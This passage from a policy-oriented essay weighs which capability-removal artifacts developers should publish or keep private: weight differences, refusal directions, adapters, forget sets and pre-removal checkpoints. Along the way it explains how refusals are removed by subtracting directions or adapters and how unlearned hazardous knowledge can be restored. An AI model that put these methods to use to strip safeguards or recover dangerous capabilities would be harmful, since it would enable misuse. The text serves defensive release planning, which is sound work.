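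A list of molecules is also a long way from a weapon. Chan and colleagues emphasise that AI has so far helped much more with digital tasks than with laboratory work. In one randomised study of 153 people, access to language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. But in a set of computer-based biology tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The drug-discovery example shows how quickly someone can reverse an objective, but not how much damage would follow.

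Developers of biological tools don't seem to have adjusted their release decisions to such risks. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

### The case for publishing

Much of what is known about reversing removals comes from people who could download somebody else's model. Qi and colleagues, for instance, could test how well TAR resists tampering because its developers had published the weights and code. Without the weights and code, other developers might have kept relying on the original claims about TAR.

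Companies often leave this kind of testing to outsiders. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful uses as a test before release. They also credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with enabling independent safety research on a nearly state-of-the-art system. They argue for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights, which matters here because a developer can describe a removal in detail without publishing every file.

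Models without refusals have legitimate uses too. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language report on Stokel-Walker's investigation, says that the developer of one removal tool attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, and the article gives no figures to support his claim. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, also accepts that these models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, though he worries about their free distribution. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because a creator loses control of a model after publishing it. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the refusal direction, would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

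Restricting access has some value even when it can't stop a determined person. Stokel-Walker notes a difference between criminals being able to remove safeguards themselves and a website offering the finished models to everyone. A restriction stops people who would use a file they could easily download but wouldn't make one themselves. This benefit shrinks as removing safeguards gets easier, and disappears once somebody publishes an equivalent file.

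Leaks limit it further. Suppose a developer gives a file to 100 approved researchers, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With ten researchers, it is about 10%. Vetting therefore works best for files that few people need, that are expensive to recreate, and that would remain dangerous for years.

### What to do with each artifact

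#### Weight differences

If the original and edited models are both public, a developer may as well publish the difference between them. Anyone can calculate it, and a ready-made file saves auditors some work.

If the original model is private and the edited model is public, the difference between their weights is as sensitive as the original, because adding it to or subtracting it from the public weights gives the original weights exactly. The developer should store the difference as securely as the original, or delete it and keep only the original. A compressed version of the difference also needs protection, since it may contain most of the same change.

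A task vector made by training a model on unwanted behaviour needs more caution, because adding it to a public model can produce more of that behaviour than the model originally showed. This happened when Ilharco and colleagues added a toxicity vector to GPT-2. Nobody has shown the same effect for hazardous knowledge, but a vector made by training on hazardous facts might have it, and the possibility is serious enough to plan for. The developer should delete both the vector and the model trained on the unwanted material once testing is finished.

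If a developer subtracts a task vector from a public model and publishes the result, anyone can recover the vector by comparing the two models' weights, even if the developer has deleted it. Task-vector negation is therefore a poor way to remove hazardous knowledge from a model that is already public. People who have the original can still use that knowledge, and the edited model might help someone make a more dangerous one.

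#### Directions

Withholding a refusal direction for a public model achieves very little. It takes minutes to recompute, a related direction often works about as well, and the file is too small to contain knowledge of a technical subject. Publishing it lets other researchers check which behaviour it controls and build defences against its removal, which seems to matter more than the brief delay secrecy would cause.

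The release of directions that restore unlearned knowledge should be considered separately. Łucki and colleagues found such directions by comparing an RMU model with the original. The original was public, so an attacker could already get the knowledge by downloading it. If a company released only the unlearned version, outsiders could not make that comparison and would find the directions hard to recompute. The directions would also be small and easy to copy, so the company should keep them private. It should still test whether outsiders can find good substitutes from the released model alone, because if they can, secrecy would add little.

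#### Adapters

A developer who wants a capability's removal to last shouldn't publicly release the base model with a separate adapter that suppresses the capability, because users can run the original model by not loading the adapter. Merging the adapter into the weights fixes this only if the adapter file and the original weights both stay private, since anyone with the adapter can easily subtract it from the merged weights.

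A company that publishes several specialised versions of a private model should remove the capability from that model before making them. If it instead makes a separate removal adapter for each version, the attack by Horwitz and colleagues may recover a model that still has the capability.

The case for publishing adapters that restore refusals is strong. Their users benefit directly, removing refusals is already easy, and withholding one file can't protect a public model's refusals. Developers should publish these adapters with checksums and test results for both harmless and harmful requests. Han and Takahashi found that their adapter made some models worse overall, so a company that installs one without testing it may restore refusals but create another problem.

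If the aligned model is private, an adapter calculated from its weights deserves closer review before release, because it reveals some information about the model, though usually much less than the full weights would.

#### Forget sets

A forget set is often the most dangerous artifact to publish, and no one has to invert it to misuse it. A direction or weight difference generally works only on the model it came from or close relatives, but the texts in a forget set can be used to train any model, including future models and those whose developers filtered the subject out of the training data.

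Finding suitable training data may be an attacker's main obstacle with filtered models, as *Deep Ignorance* argued, and a published forget set would remove that obstacle. The amount of data needed can be small. Chan and colleagues report that fine-tuning Evo 2, the filtered DNA model, on data from just 110 viruses that infect humans gave it a modest degree of an ability it had lacked.

The risk of publishing a forget set depends more on its contents than on its name. TOFU's forget set describes fictional people, so anyone can safely publish it. A set of public scientific papers is a harder case. Each paper is already available, but the selection saves an attacker the work of finding and sorting the relevant ones, and a list of titles would help nearly as much as the full texts.

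For hazardous subjects, the developer should share the data only with a small number of researchers who need them. Everyone else can test the removal method on a harmless substitute, as Rathi and Radford did when they filtered out medicine. The developer can also publish the size of the set, roughly how it was selected and how well the method worked. Other researchers couldn't replicate the work exactly, but they could find out whether the method works on something similar.

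Personal or copyrighted data are different because the developer may have promised to stop holding them. In that case, the developer should delete the forget set after checking that the removal worked. Keeping it behind a vetting process would limit public access to the texts but would still break the promise.

#### Earlier checkpoints

The model from before the removal has the capability at full strength, so anyone who obtains it needs no tool or skill to restore the capability. If the developer has never released this checkpoint, protecting it matters more than protecting any direction or adapter derived from it. Once the checkpoint is public, the developer can stop distributing it, which Casper and colleagues say can make a model much less accessible. But the developer can't recall existing copies, so restricting the directions and adapters afterwards protects very little.

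A developer that releases an unlearned model as open weights should do so in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest giving a limited group access before a full release, so that the developer can discover unexpected problems while it can still withdraw the model. Those testers should try to restore the removed capability by retraining the model, rounding its weights and steering its activations. If they succeed with little effort, the developer can still keep the weights private.

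Deleting every old checkpoint would be the safest policy against theft, but it would prevent auditors from using the old model to measure how much knowledge remains in the new one. It would also rule out the service for approved users that Li and colleagues proposed. Such a service is safer than letting vetted users download the model, because users never receive the weights and the company can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

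When a developer removes texts for privacy, the case for deleting the old model is stronger, because someone with both the old and new models can sometimes reconstruct the removed texts. The developer should finish its audit before releasing the new model, then delete the old checkpoint and its backups. Removing a capability may justify keeping the old model longer, under tight security and with a named person responsible for deciding when the company no longer needs it.
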